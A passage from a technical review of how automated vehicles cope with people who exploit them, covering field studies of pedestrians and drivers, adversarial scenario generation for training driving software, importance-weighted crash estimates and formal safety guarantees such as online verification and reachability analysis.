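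The evidence on pedestrians is just as divided. *Wait or cross?* (2026) reviews a questionnaire in which 493 Australians reported a greater intention to cross riskily in front of automated cars than human-driven ones. It also reviews a French virtual-reality experiment in which 60 people started later and took longer to cross in front of automated cars. But they accepted shorter gaps in one situation, when an automated car gave way in the near lane while a human-driven car approached in the far one. A robotaxi that gives way may thus draw someone into the path of a driver who doesn't stop.

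Drivers probably leave automated vehicles somewhat less room. It is much less certain whether pedestrians will cross in front of them at will, partly because the argument that they will is about people who have learned how automated cars behave, and most of the people studied had little experience of them.

### Repeated encounters, law and cameras

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, tested that learning in an online game. Participants drove towards a one-lane bridge 20 times while a simulated automated car approached from the other end. They earned up to 13 cents a round and lost a cent for every two seconds they took. The car that started closer had priority.

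In one group, the automated car always backed off if the participant drove on regardless, and all 16 participants who drove on once did so again. In the other group, the car retaliated in the next round by taking the bridge first and blocking it for 18 seconds, honking throughout. Of the 31 who had pushed in, 14 never did so again. One wrote that the gains were "quickly lost in the next round".

On a real street, a car may never meet the same person again. A company could retaliate against individuals only if its cars recognised them and remembered what they had done, and a car that blocked a real bridge to punish one person would also delay everyone waiting behind them. But a fleet drives in the same city every day. If people learn what they can get away with around robotaxis and tell their friends, the company is playing a repeated game with the whole population, in which its move is how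 its cars generally drive.

Law can discourage jaywalking. Michieli and Badia (2018), in *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, suggest that cities may need new traffic regulations for this reason. Millard-Ball mentions fences and stricter enforcement against jaywalking, or instead giving busy streets over to pedestrians. Even small fines could deter people, because they gain little by crossing. If police caught one offender in 1,000 and fined them $100, the average fine would be 10 cents per crossing, while 20 seconds saved is worth about 8 cents at $15 an hour, though police probably catch far fewer offenders than that.

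The cameras on a robotaxi could raise that share. But the Denver police have the man's description and his car's registration, and still don't know whether they can charge him. Someone who only held up a car for ten seconds may not have committed an offence worth pursuing.

### Whether assertive driving can deter exploitation

By late 2025, Waymo had made its cars less deferential. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) reports that Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management, told the Wall Street Journal that the company wanted its cars to be "confidently assertive". Ludwick said expanding in San Francisco required this because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic, and gave the example of crossing a double yellow line to get round a stopped delivery truck. In an NPR interview, *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving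 ettiquete?* (WUKY, 2025), Bindley recalled that a Waymo used to let the other car go whenever two arrived together at a four-way stop. Now a Waymo that gets there first is more likely to take its turn. Waymo denied teaching its cars to bend rules, though police in San Bruno had stopped one for an illegal U-turn that September. Bindley compared the cars to a nice guy tired of being taken advantage of, but Waymo's stated reason for the change was traffic flow.

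Some drivers push in only because it always works, and an automated vehicle can discourage them by taking its turn. A stronger form of assertiveness is to keep a small chance of not yielding to someone in the vehicle's path. Soni and Fox tested this with a model called Sequential Chicken, in which a pedestrian and a vehicle approach the same point and each chooses at every step to go fast or slow. Under the model's best strategies, both become more likely to yield as they get closer, but there is always some chance that neither will.

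They ran the model on a real one-person vehicle, and 27 volunteers each crossed in front of it 20 times. The vehicle moved at only 0.2 metres per second, and the volunteers had to walk in tiny steps to match. In contested moments, the pedestrian went first 57% of the time and the vehicle 43%. The model fitted best if the volunteers valued avoiding a "crash" only as much as saving 3 seconds, which suggests that they were mostly avoiding an uncomfortably close approach. The experiment didn't include a vehicle that always yields for comparison, so it doesn't show how much difference the threat made. Three times the safety operator had to stop the vehicle. The volunteers said afterwards that they had been testing the operator and would otherwise have been less aggressive, which is a small example of the exploitation that the model is meant to prevent.

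At normal speeds, a real threat of collision would be indefensible. With the earlier numbers, deterrence requires hitting about one in 100,000 of the people who step out. If a million people a year did so, cars would hit ten of them. The threat would deter only people who weigh the risk, but some of those hit would be children chasing a ball or people who had misjudged the car's speed.

Discomfort and delay can replace the threat of a collision in deterring people from stepping in front of an automated vehicle. Suppose the vehicle first brakes as it would for a child, then rolls forward at walking pace, 1.5 metres per second. If it responds within 0.3 seconds and brakes at 6 metres per second squared, it can stop in about 0.6 metres, compared with more than 11 metres from 10 metres per second. It can therefore show that it intends to go and still stop for someone who freezes. This is probably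 enough to discourage people who saunter across to save time, but not someone who is willing to stand there. It also relies on the sensors working at close range.

Even mild assertiveness adds some risk while people adjust. A San Francisco driver who has learned over several years that Waymos always give way at a tie may set off just as the Waymo does. One pedestrian told Bindley he was caught off guard when a Waymo accelerated the moment he had passed its front. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a CNN investigation that found close calls with pedestrians and cyclists, but does not tie them to the new driving style. Waymo's favourable crash record doesn't show that the new style is safe either, because it includes years of more timid driving. A fairer test would compare near misses on the same streets before and after the software changed, counting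 separately the people who had stepped out by mistake.

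## Simulated adversaries in testing and training

Dangerous encounters are rare in recorded traffic, so developers use programs that search in simulation for scenes in which the driving software fails. Developers then use these scenes to test the software before release and to train it.

### How a search finds a failure

Most searches start from a real scene. The Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of recorded traffic, supplies nine-second scenes that a simulator can rebuild with the driving software in control of the ego vehicle. The search program then repeats these steps:

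1. Choose a road user whose path comes close to the ego vehicle's.
2. Generate other paths that this road user might have taken, often with a program trained to predict real traffic.
3. Pick a path that is both dangerous and plausible.
4. Run the driving software in the altered scene, record whether it fails, and use the result to choose the next path.

CAT, a method from 2023, handles the third step by multiplying three probabilities. *From Attacks to Curricula* (Mei, Nie and colleagues, 2026) lists them: how likely a real driver is to take the path, how likely the ego vehicle is to respond in a particular way, and how likely the two paths then are to collide. Suppose a sharp cut-in has a 5% probability in ordinary traffic and would cause a crash 40% of the time, while a swerve into the ego vehicle's door has a 0.01% probability and would always cause one. The products are 0.02 and 0.0001,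 so CAT picks the cut-in.

The fourth step matters because a path that hits a car replaying its recorded movements may miss one that can brake. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) compares a new generator, SAGE, with earlier ones, including CAT. CAT's attacks succeeded in 94.85% of scenes when the ego vehicle was replayed, but in only 30.33% when a trained program was driving.

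*Proposal-Conditioned Latent Diffusion for Closed-Loop Traffic Scenario Generation* (Phoolari, Kara and colleagues, 2026) traces how methods for simulating adversaries developed. STRIVE (2022) used optimisation to adjust paths gradually towards a crash, while a learned model of ordinary traffic kept them plausible. KING (2022) added limits on how a car can physically move, and CAT made the search part of training. Other researchers use reinforcement learning to train a program that controls the other car and is rewarded when the ego vehicle fails. The newest methods steer generative models, which have learned from recordings to produce whole traffic scenes. Phoolari and colleagues use a diffusion model, which turns random noise into traffic in small steps, and push the paths towards danger during those steps.

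*CCFM* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) fixes the type of collision in advance (rear-end, side, cut-in or head-on) and corrects the generated path at each step so that it ends in that collision. This caused collisions in up to 46.4% of scenes from one dataset and 83.1% from another. *KG-ASG* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) adds up to two supporting vehicles that leave the ego vehicle less room to escape while a single car causes the crash. Such scenes can help engineers study particular kinds of impact, but they are less useful for judging how well the software drives, because a collision may have been unavoidable.

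### The min-max objective and its flaw

In adversarial training, the driving program and the adversary improve against each other. If θ stands for the adjustable numbers in the driving program π and ψ for those in the adversary, the objective is

max over θ, min over ψ, of the average of J(π, s′).

Here s′ is a scene that the adversary has altered, and J is the driving program's score in that scene. The score rises with progress along the route and falls sharply after a crash. The adversary searches for the traffic that produces the lowest score, and the driving program then learns to raise its score in that traffic.

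An adversary can satisfy this objective by creating collisions that no driver could avoid. Suppose a van pulls out 4 metres ahead of an ego vehicle travelling at 10 metres per second, with no room to steer round it. Even braking at once at 8 metres per second squared, the vehicle needs 6.25 metres to stop. Every action ends in a crash and a similar penalty, so the program learns almost nothing about which action was better. At 5 metres per second, the vehicle would have stopped in about 1.6 metres, so after many such scenes the program may learn to drive slowly everywhere.

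The SAGE experiments showed something like this timidity. Driving programs trained only on recorded traffic crashed in 44% of adversarial scenes and completed 62% of the route. Programs trained against simple rule-based attacks crashed in 33% of scenes, but their average speed was about a third lower and they completed 50% of the route. Programs trained with CAT were about a fifth slower than the first group and completed 58%. Programs trained with SAGE crashed in 31% of scenes, drove slightly faster than the first group and completed 69%. SAGE began with mild attacks and gradually made them harsher and more frequent, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of unavoidable collisions.

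### What makes a scene solvable

For a scene to be solvable, meaning that some way of driving avoids the collision, Mei and colleagues require that

max over all π in Π of J(π, s′) ≥ δ,

where Π is the set of all possible driving programs and δ is a minimum acceptable score. They want the adversary to make the current program's score as low as possible while keeping this condition true.

The definition does not limit the information the successful program may use. Suppose a car speeds out from behind a parked lorry, and the ego vehicle can avoid it only by starting to brake before it appears. A program that happens to brake early enough solves the scene, although no driver could have known to do so. A stricter definition would count only programs that rely on what the ego vehicle can observe.

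The score also has to reward progress, because otherwise many scenes would count as solvable by a program that never moved. Whether a scene is solvable can depend on when it starts. If it starts as the van pulls out 4 metres ahead, a collision is unavoidable, but if it starts five seconds earlier, a driver who slowed down near the side road could avoid the van.

Nobody can try every possible driving program, so Mei and colleagues count a scene as solvable if one expert program avoids a collision and completes at least 85% of the route. The expert reads every other vehicle's future positions from the simulator. It brakes for threats from ahead or the side, and speeds up to escape a threat from behind if the road ahead is clear.

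This test can reject solvable scenes and accept unsolvable ones. The expert steers only to follow its lane, so it may fail in a scene that a quick swerve would have solved. It also knows the future, so it may succeed where no real driver could have reacted in time. Training on scenes of this second kind could bring back some of the timidity, since the ego vehicle would learn to brake for cars it cannot yet see.

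### AlignADV

Mei and colleagues use this test in a training method called AlignADV, published in June 2026. It changes both the adversary that generates the scenes and the order in which the driving program trains on them.

The adversary starts as a program that predicts traffic. For each recorded scene, it proposes 32 paths for another vehicle, and the expert drives through each one. The researchers then pair a solvable path w with an unsolvable path l, and train the adversary to minimise

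−ln σ(β ln[G(w)/G₀(w)] − β ln[G(l)/G₀(l)]).

G is the probability that the adversary gives a path, G₀ is that probability before this training, σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The loss falls as the adversary raises the probability of the solvable path and lowers that of the unsolvable one. If none of the 32 paths is solvable, the researchers prefer one that lets the expert get further.

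This reduced the number of unsolvable paths from 606 to 20, out of roughly 15,000. The remaining scenes were about as dangerous as before, with vehicles coming within 0.58 seconds of a collision on average. But 96% of the paths were solvable even without the correction, so unavoidable collisions were already a small part of the training material.

AlignADV also predicts which scenes the driving program will fail. It presents the program with 149 fixed traffic situations and records how the program would steer and accelerate in each. The researchers call the resulting list of numbers a behavioural fingerprint. A second network estimates the program's probability of getting through a scene from the fingerprint and the program's intended actions there. In the tenth of cases that the network rated most likely to fail, the program failed 88.5% of the time. The fingerprint contributed little, since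 the figure was 87.4% without it.

The program then trains on each scene in proportion to its predicted chance of failure, so a scene with a 70% chance comes up seven times as often as one with a 10% chance. This makes it more important that scenes be solvable, because an impossible scene always has a high chance of failure and would keep coming up.

Mei and colleagues trained on 382 recorded scenes and tested on 98 others. The table compares their full method with simpler versions. The versions in the middle rows use the solvable adversary but choose practice scenes differently.

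| Training method | Crash rate, normal traffic | Route completed, normal traffic | Crash rate, adversarial traffic | Route completed, adversarial traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 18.65% | 73.69% | 40.31% | 65.77% |
| CAT | 15.95% | 75.73% | 35.77% | 67.68% |
| Solvable adversary, random choice | 14.79% | 77.84% | 33.27% | 70.10% |
| Solvable adversary, fixed difficulty ranking | 14.70% | 74.47% | 35.50% | 66.21% |
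| Solvable adversary, based on past results | 14.85% | 77.13% | 34.97% | 69.22% |
| Full AlignADV | 11.80% | 79.30% | 31.37% | 71.66% |

In normal traffic, the solvable adversary alone reduced the crash rate by 1.2 percentage points compared with CAT. This is less than the rate typically varies between training runs, so it is weak evidence that removing unavoidable collisions prevents crashes. Predicting which scenes the program would fail reduced the rate by another 3 points. The gain in route completion is more consistent, which fits the argument about timidity.

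The full method also needed fewer training steps than CAT. It brought the crash rate in normal traffic below 16% after 564,274 steps, 40.6% fewer than CAT's 950,002. In adversarial traffic, it reached the 36% target in 30.9% fewer steps. Both targets are just above CAT's final crash rates, so CAT reached them only near the end of its million steps. Less favorable targets could have given different reductions.

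The AlignADV experiment is small by current standards. Its million training steps amount to about 28 hours of simulated driving, and the best program still crashed in more than one in nine ordinary scenes. Spiced self-play, with about 63 years of practice, had collisions in 2.0% of the recorded scenes in its own test. AlignADV shows how to use limited practice well, but not whether its adversary would help a program that already drives competently.

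### ScenePilot and ADV-0

*ScenePilot* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also looks for scenes that are avoidable in principle but make the driving system fail. It uses physics instead of an expert driver to judge avoidability. Its adversary is trained by reinforcement learning to maximise the risk to the ego vehicle, subject to a minimum score for physical feasibility. That score compares the gap between the vehicles with the distance they need to stop, and allows for how far they could move sideways in the time left.

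ScenePilot checks feasibility at every moment because an average over the whole run could hide a few impossible ones. If a moment is infeasible, or the next one will be, the adversary's training prioritizes restoring feasibility. The feasibility calculation assumes instant reactions and maximum braking, so a scene that ScenePilot counts as avoidable may still be impossible for any real driver to avoid.

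ScenePilot caused crashes in 89.3% of runs across eight kinds of traffic situation, compared with 83.1% for ChatScene, the best earlier method. The driving programs in this test were very limited, as each received only four numbers: the distance to the next point on its route, its speed, its turning rate, and whether a vehicle was in front. In a separate test with 100 left turns, these three programs crashed in 57 to 88% of ScenePilot's scenes, while three stronger systems crashed in 11 to 16%.

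Ruan and colleagues then trained one of the limited programs on the scenes and tested it on routes it had not seen. Its crash rate fell from 85.4% to 7.2%, or to 13.4% when it trained on ChatScene's scenes instead. Training on ScenePilot's scenes led to a much lower crash rate than training on ChatScene's for lane changes (12.5% against 55%), but a higher one for obstacles on a straight road (20% against 5%). Each situation had only about 40 test cases, so these differences are rough.

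*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) presents a third method, ADV-0, which limits how unusual the traffic can be instead of requiring a solvable scene. Its adversary lowers the driving program's whole score and therefore also looks for ways to make the vehicle stall or leave its route. The ideal adversary chooses a path Y with a probability proportional to

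P(Y) × exp(−J(Y)/T),

where P(Y) is the path's probability in ordinary traffic, J(Y) is the driving program's score if the other vehicle takes that path, and T sets how strongly the adversary favours damaging paths. Suppose another car drives normally 90% of the time, cuts in 9% of the time and swerves into the ego vehicle 1% of the time, giving scores of 50, 20 and 0. If T is 10, the adversary drives normally 21% of the time, cuts in 43% of the time and swerves 35% of the time. If T is close to zero, it nearly always swerves.

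In the experiments, a very small T produced worse drivers than a moderate one, probably because the adversary overwhelmed them early in training. This fits the concern about unavoidable collisions, although ADV-0 does not check for them.

The paper also proves a lower limit on the program's average score in real traffic. The limit is the program's score against the adversary minus a penalty that grows with the square root of D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the adversary's traffic and ordinary traffic. With a discount factor of 0.99, a common setting for how much future rewards count, the penalty is about 140 × √D times the highest possible score. Even when D is only 0.01, the penalty is 14 times the highest possible score, so the limit guarantees nothing useful. The proof also assumes that real traffic stays close to the model of ordinary traffic, but people who target automated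 vehicles may not behave that way.

### Why a failure rate from a search is not a crash rate

A search produces dangerous scenes far more often than real traffic does, so its failure rate does not show how often a vehicle would crash in real traffic. Importance weighting corrects for this if the tester knows how much more often each scene occurs in the test than on the road. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes the underlying technique, importance sampling, as drawing cases from a distribution that overrepresents the rare event.

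Suppose that a particular kind of cut-in happens once per million miles on real roads and once per hundred miles in the test. The test makes it 10,000 times as frequent, so each resulting crash should count as 1/10,000 of a crash. If the vehicle crashes 4 times in 1,000 test miles, the estimate is

4 × (1/10,000) = 0.0004 crashes per 1,000 miles, or 0.4 per million real miles.

Without the correction, the estimate would be 4,000 per million. The test is also much faster than ordinary driving, because a vehicle with this crash rate would need about 10 million real miles to have four such crashes.

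The general formula is

crash rate = Σ p(x) c(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × c(x),

where p(x) is how often scene x occurs in real traffic, q(x) is how often it occurs in the test, and c(x) is the chance that the vehicle crashes in it. The fraction p(x)/q(x) is the weight.

Weights can change which problem an engineer should fix first. Suppose the same 1,000 test miles include one crash after a common kind of merge that happens once per 10,000 real miles and once per 50 test miles. The crash has a weight of 1/200, so it adds 5 crashes per million real miles to the estimate, more than ten times as many as the four cut-in crashes together.

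The accuracy of the estimate depends on the weights and the number of crashes. The example test includes about ten cut-ins, and four crashes in ten are compatible with a true chance of a crash per cut-in of about 12% to 74%. If the cut-in happens three times as often as the tester believes, the true crash rate is also three times the estimate. Weighting also cannot account for scenes that occur in real traffic but never in the test.

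The methodology paper that accompanies *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* uses importance sampling in simulated traffic that combines ordinary driving with added dangerous manoeuvres. It cites a study in which over 90% of automated vehicles' crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. A search that generates only hostile drivers could miss most of these crashes.

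*Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2025) measures how large the set of dangerous situations is for each vehicle instead of estimating frequencies. The paper argues that for highly automated vehicles this gives approximately the same comparison as crash rates. The method may help a developer choose between two versions of its software, but it does not give the number of crashes per mile.

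The frequencies can also depend on the vehicle. Some of the field data suggests that people leave automated vehicles less room than they leave human drivers. If so, recordings of traffic around human drivers would give cut-ins the wrong weight. The weights might change again if a company made its cars more assertive. A tester would need recordings of traffic around the vehicle itself, and would have to update them as people learned how it behaves.

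### Whether training against one adversary protects against another

The ADV-0 paper includes the broadest test of this question. The researchers trained programs in several ways and tested each in five kinds of traffic. The table gives crash rates averaged over six learning algorithms.

| Training | Recorded traffic | ADV-0 attacks | CAT attacks | SAGE attacks | Rule-based attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
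| Recorded traffic only | 20.9% | 37.4% | 36.8% | 33.9% | 31.0% |
| Rule-based attacks | 20.1% | 33.1% | 31.1% | 31.2% | 27.9% |
| CAT | 18.3% | 33.2% | 31.3% | 30.7% | 26.1% |
| ADV-0 | 15.9% | 28.9% | 27.1% | 26.3% | 21.7% |

Training against any of these adversaries reduced crashes in every kind of traffic. The table gives little support for the paper's claim that earlier methods often do well against their own attacks and worse against unfamiliar ones. Programs trained with CAT did no better against CAT's attacks than programs trained on rule-based attacks did.

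The SAGE experiments showed more specialisation. Programs trained with CAT crashed in 29.8% of CAT's scenes and 38.9% of rule-based ones, compared with 45.4% and 46.1% for programs trained only on recorded traffic. CAT training reduced the crash rate by about 16 percentage points in CAT's own scenes and 7 in the rule-based ones, so a little under half of the reduction carried over.

These adversaries all alter traffic in scenes from the same dataset and run in the same simulator, MetaDrive, and the teams that developed SAGE, ADV-0 and AlignADV overlap. Good results across them are therefore weaker evidence than good results from five independent tests. ADV-0's developers also tested programs in recorded scenes chosen for danger, such as those where two road users came within 0.4 seconds of colliding. With reactive traffic, programs trained with ADV-0 had a close call without a crash in 63%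 of these scenes, compared with 83% for CAT and 90% for programs trained only on recorded traffic.

An adversary can also interfere with what the vehicle observes. Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense*, trained a driving program against brief disturbances to its observations at critical moments. Its collision rate was still 26.83% lower than that of earlier methods when the disturbances were continuous. This is evidence that the training protects against different timings of one kind of attack, but not that the program would cope better with a driver who cuts in.

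The transfer tests also leave out much of the hostile behaviour that robotaxis have met on real roads. Most of the simulated adversaries try to cause a collision, whereas the man in Denver put out cones and waited. ADV-0's adversary comes closest to his behaviour, because it gains whenever the ego vehicle loses progress, and some of its attacks left the vehicle stalled at a junction. Against those attacks, programs trained with ADV-0 completed 69.5% of the route, compared with 62.2% for programs trained only on recorded traffic. But the figures do not separate routes that ended in a crash from those on which the vehicle got stuck.

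## Guarantees against every physically possible behaviour

A search through simulated traffic can find failures, but it can't establish that none are left. A proof that covered everything other road users might do could establish this. The strongest such proof would show that the ego vehicle never collides with anyone, however others drive. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call an action "absolutely safe" if no accident can ever follow it, and their example of a car surrounded by traffic shows that sometimes no such action exists.

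Suppose the ego vehicle is driving at 25 metres per second on a motorway, with a car 1.5 metres to its side and others close in front and behind. If the driver alongside swerves towards it, accelerating sideways at 4 metres per second squared, the gap closes in about 0.9 seconds. Braking at 8 metres per second squared for that long would drop the ego vehicle back by about 3 metres, which is less than a car's length, and the car behind might hit it. The vehicle could avoid this risk only by never letting anyone drive beside it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that every highway with more than two lanes creates such situations, so forbidding them would amount to "staying in the parking lot".

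Engineers can still prove weaker promises, which leave out either some kinds of collision or some kinds of behaviour by others.

### How fast a reachable set grows

A reachable set contains every position that a road user could occupy by a given time under stated limits. *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules* (Koschi and Althoff, 2020) assumes by default that a car can accelerate at up to 8 metres per second squared in any direction. After t seconds, the car can be up to ½ × 8 × t² metres from where it would have been at constant velocity, which is 4 metres after one second, 16 after two and 36 after three.

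A lane is about 3.5 metres wide, so within a second the set of positions another car could reach extends into the lanes on both sides. After three seconds the set is a disc 72 metres across, and the discs of two cars driving 40 metres apart cover every lane for 112 metres. An ego vehicle that needs three seconds to complete a manoeuvre and must keep out of both discs has almost no free road to move into.

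Much of the disc is unrealistic. For a car travelling at 10 metres per second, it runs from 6 metres behind the starting point to 66 metres ahead. The car would have to reach 34 metres per second (122 km/h) to get to the far end, and stop and reverse to get to the near end. Koschi and Althoff shrink the set with further limits from physics and traffic law. They assume that engine power restricts acceleration above 7 metres per second, and that cars don't reverse, exceed the speed limit by more than 20% or use the lanes for oncoming traffic. On a street with a 50 km/h limit, the same car's set then runs from about 6 to 45 metres ahead and stays on its own side of the road. This leaves the automated vehicle room to drive, but the set no longer covers everything the other driver could physically do.

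Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, get a smaller set by observing each driver. The software starts with an estimate of how hard the driver accelerates, brakes and steers, and enlarges it whenever the driver exceeds it. For a driver who stays within 2 metres per second squared, the uncertainty in position after three seconds is 9 metres instead of 36. However, the set is too small for the first hard swerve, which is the one that matters if the driver is hostile. Yang and colleagues note that the method matches worst-case analysis if the initial estimate includes the worst case. But the estimate never shrinks, so the set would then stay at its worst-case size.

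### Standing still before any impact

The guarantee can instead be that the vehicle will be stationary if a collision happens. Bouraine, Fraichard and Salhi call this passive motion safety, and propose it for robots that move among unknown objects and can see only part of their surroundings. The robot must avoid any state in which every braking path would make it hit something before it stopped.

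Koschi and Althoff tested a version of this on a BMW in a car park. The car followed a fixed path at 2 metres per second, and its intended plan took no account of pedestrians. In each cycle, the software added a braking phase to the plan and checked that the car would stop within 1.6 seconds without entering any area that a pedestrian could reach. When a pedestrian blocked the path, no new plan passed the check, so the car carried out the last approved one and stopped. It set off again a few seconds later, after the pedestrian walked away.

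Passive safety is much harder to achieve at road speeds. Braking from 10 metres per second at 8 metres per second squared takes 1.25 seconds, and in that time a neighbouring car's reachable set grows by 6.25 metres, nearly two lanes. To drive past a car 1.5 metres to its side, the ego vehicle must be able to stop within 0.6 seconds, which limits it to about 18 km/h even if it reacts instantly. This limit is somewhat too strict, because a real car has to turn before it can move sideways, but traffic could not flow at anything close to that speed.

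A stopped vehicle can still cause a crash, for example if a lorry runs into it in a motorway lane. A stricter version of passive safety therefore also requires the vehicle to leave others enough room to avoid it. Neither version requires it to move again, so the robotaxis trapped by cones in Denver satisfied both.

### A fallback manoeuvre renewed in every cycle

For ordinary roads, researchers at the Technical University of Munich limit the promise to lawful behaviour by others. Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020), in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, define "legal safety" to mean that the vehicle never causes an accident, whatever other road users do within the traffic rules. Online verification means that the vehicle checks this while driving, for the situation in front of it, instead of relying on tests before release. Pek and Althoff,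 in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, describe one cycle:

1. The planner proposes a path, usually based on what other road users will most likely do.
2. The software computes every position that the others could lawfully reach over the next few seconds.
3. It finds the last moment at which the vehicle could still safely abandon the proposed path.
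4. From that moment, it plans a fallback manoeuvre, either braking or swerving. The manoeuvre has to end in a state that stays safe indefinitely, such as standing still in a permitted place.
5. If all this succeeds, the vehicle may follow the proposed path up to that moment and then the fallback. If not, it keeps the plan that it approved in the previous cycle.

The proof is by induction, as for the *Rules of the Road* protocol, but it assumes only that other road users obey traffic law. The vehicle starts stationary, and staying there is a safe plan. Suppose it has an approved plan in some cycle. In the next cycle, either a new plan passes the check or the vehicle continues with the old one. The old plan is still safe, because the earlier check covered everything that others could lawfully have done since. The vehicle therefore has a safe plan in every cycle.

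For example, the vehicle may have approval to drive normally for one more second and then brake. If the next check fails half a second later, it still has half a second of normal driving before it must brake. If a new plan passes the check in that time, the passengers won't notice anything. The proof still holds if the software finds no new plan or runs out of time, as long as the old plan stays in place.

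Pek and Althoff carried out 127 driving experiments with a BMW 7 Series. In one, they gave it a deliberately bad planner that chose random speeds and weaved from side to side. The car accelerated to about 10 metres per second towards a foam dummy car in its lane, and the fallback manoeuvre stopped it just short of the dummy. In another, a simulated car cut in ahead and braked hard, and the BMW swerved onto the hard shoulder. The traffic situations were simple, but they tested the claim that the method works with any planner.

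To find out how often the check would interrupt normal driving, the researchers recorded a person driving a 17 km route near Munich and treated the driver's inputs as the planner's proposals. They reported the drive with the most interruptions, in which 101 of 6,157 checks failed.

| Reason for the failed check | Number of checks |
|---|---|
| Driver was too close to the car ahead | 26 |
| Perception was too uncertain | 18 |
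| Pedestrian suddenly entered the road | 3 |
| Software didn't know who had priority | 33 |
| Solver failed to find a fallback that existed | 14 |
| Car ahead drove off the edge of the map | 7 |

Pek and Althoff consider the first three reasons justified and the other three unjustified. The unjustified failures made up 0.87% of all checks, and the longest would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by about 30%. That is a small disruption, but the data come from one route on one afternoon, and a recording can't show how a driver behind would have reacted to the unexpected braking.

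Telling the software who has priority is the obvious remedy for the largest group of unjustified failures, but it makes the set of lawful behaviours depend on a coordination protocol. If the other car follows an incompatible protocol, the ego vehicle's check may rule out what that car is about to do.

### Road users who exceed the assumed limits

Koschi and Althoff's software drops a limit for any road user who breaks it. If a driver goes the wrong way down a lane, the software stops assuming that this driver keeps to the permitted direction. CommonRoad's *SPOT*, the web page for an earlier version of the tool, explains that this enlarges the area the other vehicle might occupy and leaves the ego vehicle less room. On four test drives, the software had to relax its limits this often:

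| Limit | Share of predictions in which the software relaxed it |
|---|---|
| Motor vehicles accelerate or brake at no more than 8 m/s² | 0.03% |
| Motor vehicles exceed the speed limit by no more than 20% | 0.21% |
| Motor vehicles stay in permitted lanes | 2.27% |
| Pedestrians move at no more than 2 m/s | 5.83% |
| Cyclists stay in permitted lanes | 31.07% |

Koschi and Althoff attribute most of these cases to measurement errors and gaps in the map rather than misconduct. The pedestrian limit is also so low that anyone jogging would exceed it.

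Relaxing a limit on another road user's predicted behaviour protects the vehicle only from then on, because the vehicle checked its current fallback plan against the smaller set of behaviours. If a driver runs a red light while the ego vehicle is crossing, there may be no safe plan left. In that case, Koschi and Althoff recommend switching to a mode that tries to reduce the severity of the impact. A hostile driver can therefore defeat the guarantee with one well-timed illegal move. Pek and Althoff could still demonstrate that the other driver broke the rules, which matters in court.

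The software can't predict the movements of road users it hasn't detected, so Koschi and Althoff add imaginary ones wherever a real one might emerge from behind an obstruction. On the test drives, the software predicted the movements of 211,863 imaginary road users and 163,715 real ones. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) also uses the fact that nobody has emerged to narrow down what could be hidden. If a parked van hides 20 metres of a side road, and the ego vehicle has watched both ends for four seconds without seeing anyone enter or leave, a car moving through at a steady 10 metres per second would already have come out. Anything still behind the van is slower, stationary or just setting off, so the ego vehicle can approach faster than if it had to allow for a car at full speed. This guarantee assumes that the sensors detect everything in view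 and that hidden road users obey the rules.

### The other vehicle as a pursuer

The methods above check a planned movement against everything that others might do, but the ego vehicle can also respond while the other vehicle is moving. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, named after the type of equation used to compute it, accounts for this by treating the encounter as a pursuit in which the other vehicle does whatever it can to cause a collision and the ego vehicle tries to escape.

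*DualShield* (2026) applies the method to an automated vehicle among human-driven cars. Let x describe the other car's position and motion relative to the ego vehicle. The value of x is

V(x) = max over the ego vehicle's driving, min over the other car's driving, of the smallest gap between them up to time T.

The gap counts as negative if the cars overlap. If V(x) is zero or more, the ego vehicle can avoid a collision until time T, even with a perfect pursuer. If V(x) is negative, a perfect pursuer can force a collision.

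Suppose a pursuer is behind the ego vehicle in a single lane, closing at 4 metres per second. The ego vehicle can accelerate at 4 metres per second squared and the pursuer at 2. If both accelerate as hard as they can, the closing speed falls to zero in two seconds, during which the gap shrinks by 4 metres. The ego vehicle therefore escapes with 2 metres to spare if it starts 6 metres ahead (V = 2), but gets hit if it starts 3 metres ahead (V = −1). If the two accelerations are swapped, the pursuer can eventually close any gap. To be safe for three seconds, the ego vehicle would then need a starting gap of 4 × 3 + ½ × 2 × 3² = 21 metres.

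Very few drivers are pursuers, so the method is still too cautious for ordinary traffic. It is the right calculation against someone intent on a crash, but only against one such person at a time. The boxed-in car can escape the car on its left by moving right, and the car on its right by moving left. V may therefore be positive for each of them separately even though the boxed-in car can't escape both.

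Calculating V is slow, so DualShield computes it in advance and looks it up while driving. With 50 possible values for each of five quantities, the lookup table has 312 million entries, and adding a second pursuer described by three more quantities would raise that to 39 trillion. A neural network can avoid this growth by replacing the table. Dallas, Lew and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle*, trained one on manoeuvres that only just avoid trouble, because those mark the edge of the safe set. In tests that included a racing car under the shared control of a person and a computer, the network ran in about 3 milliseconds and failed less often than with other training data. But the network's estimate of that edge can be wrong, so it doesn't prove the car is safe unless someone bounds its errors.

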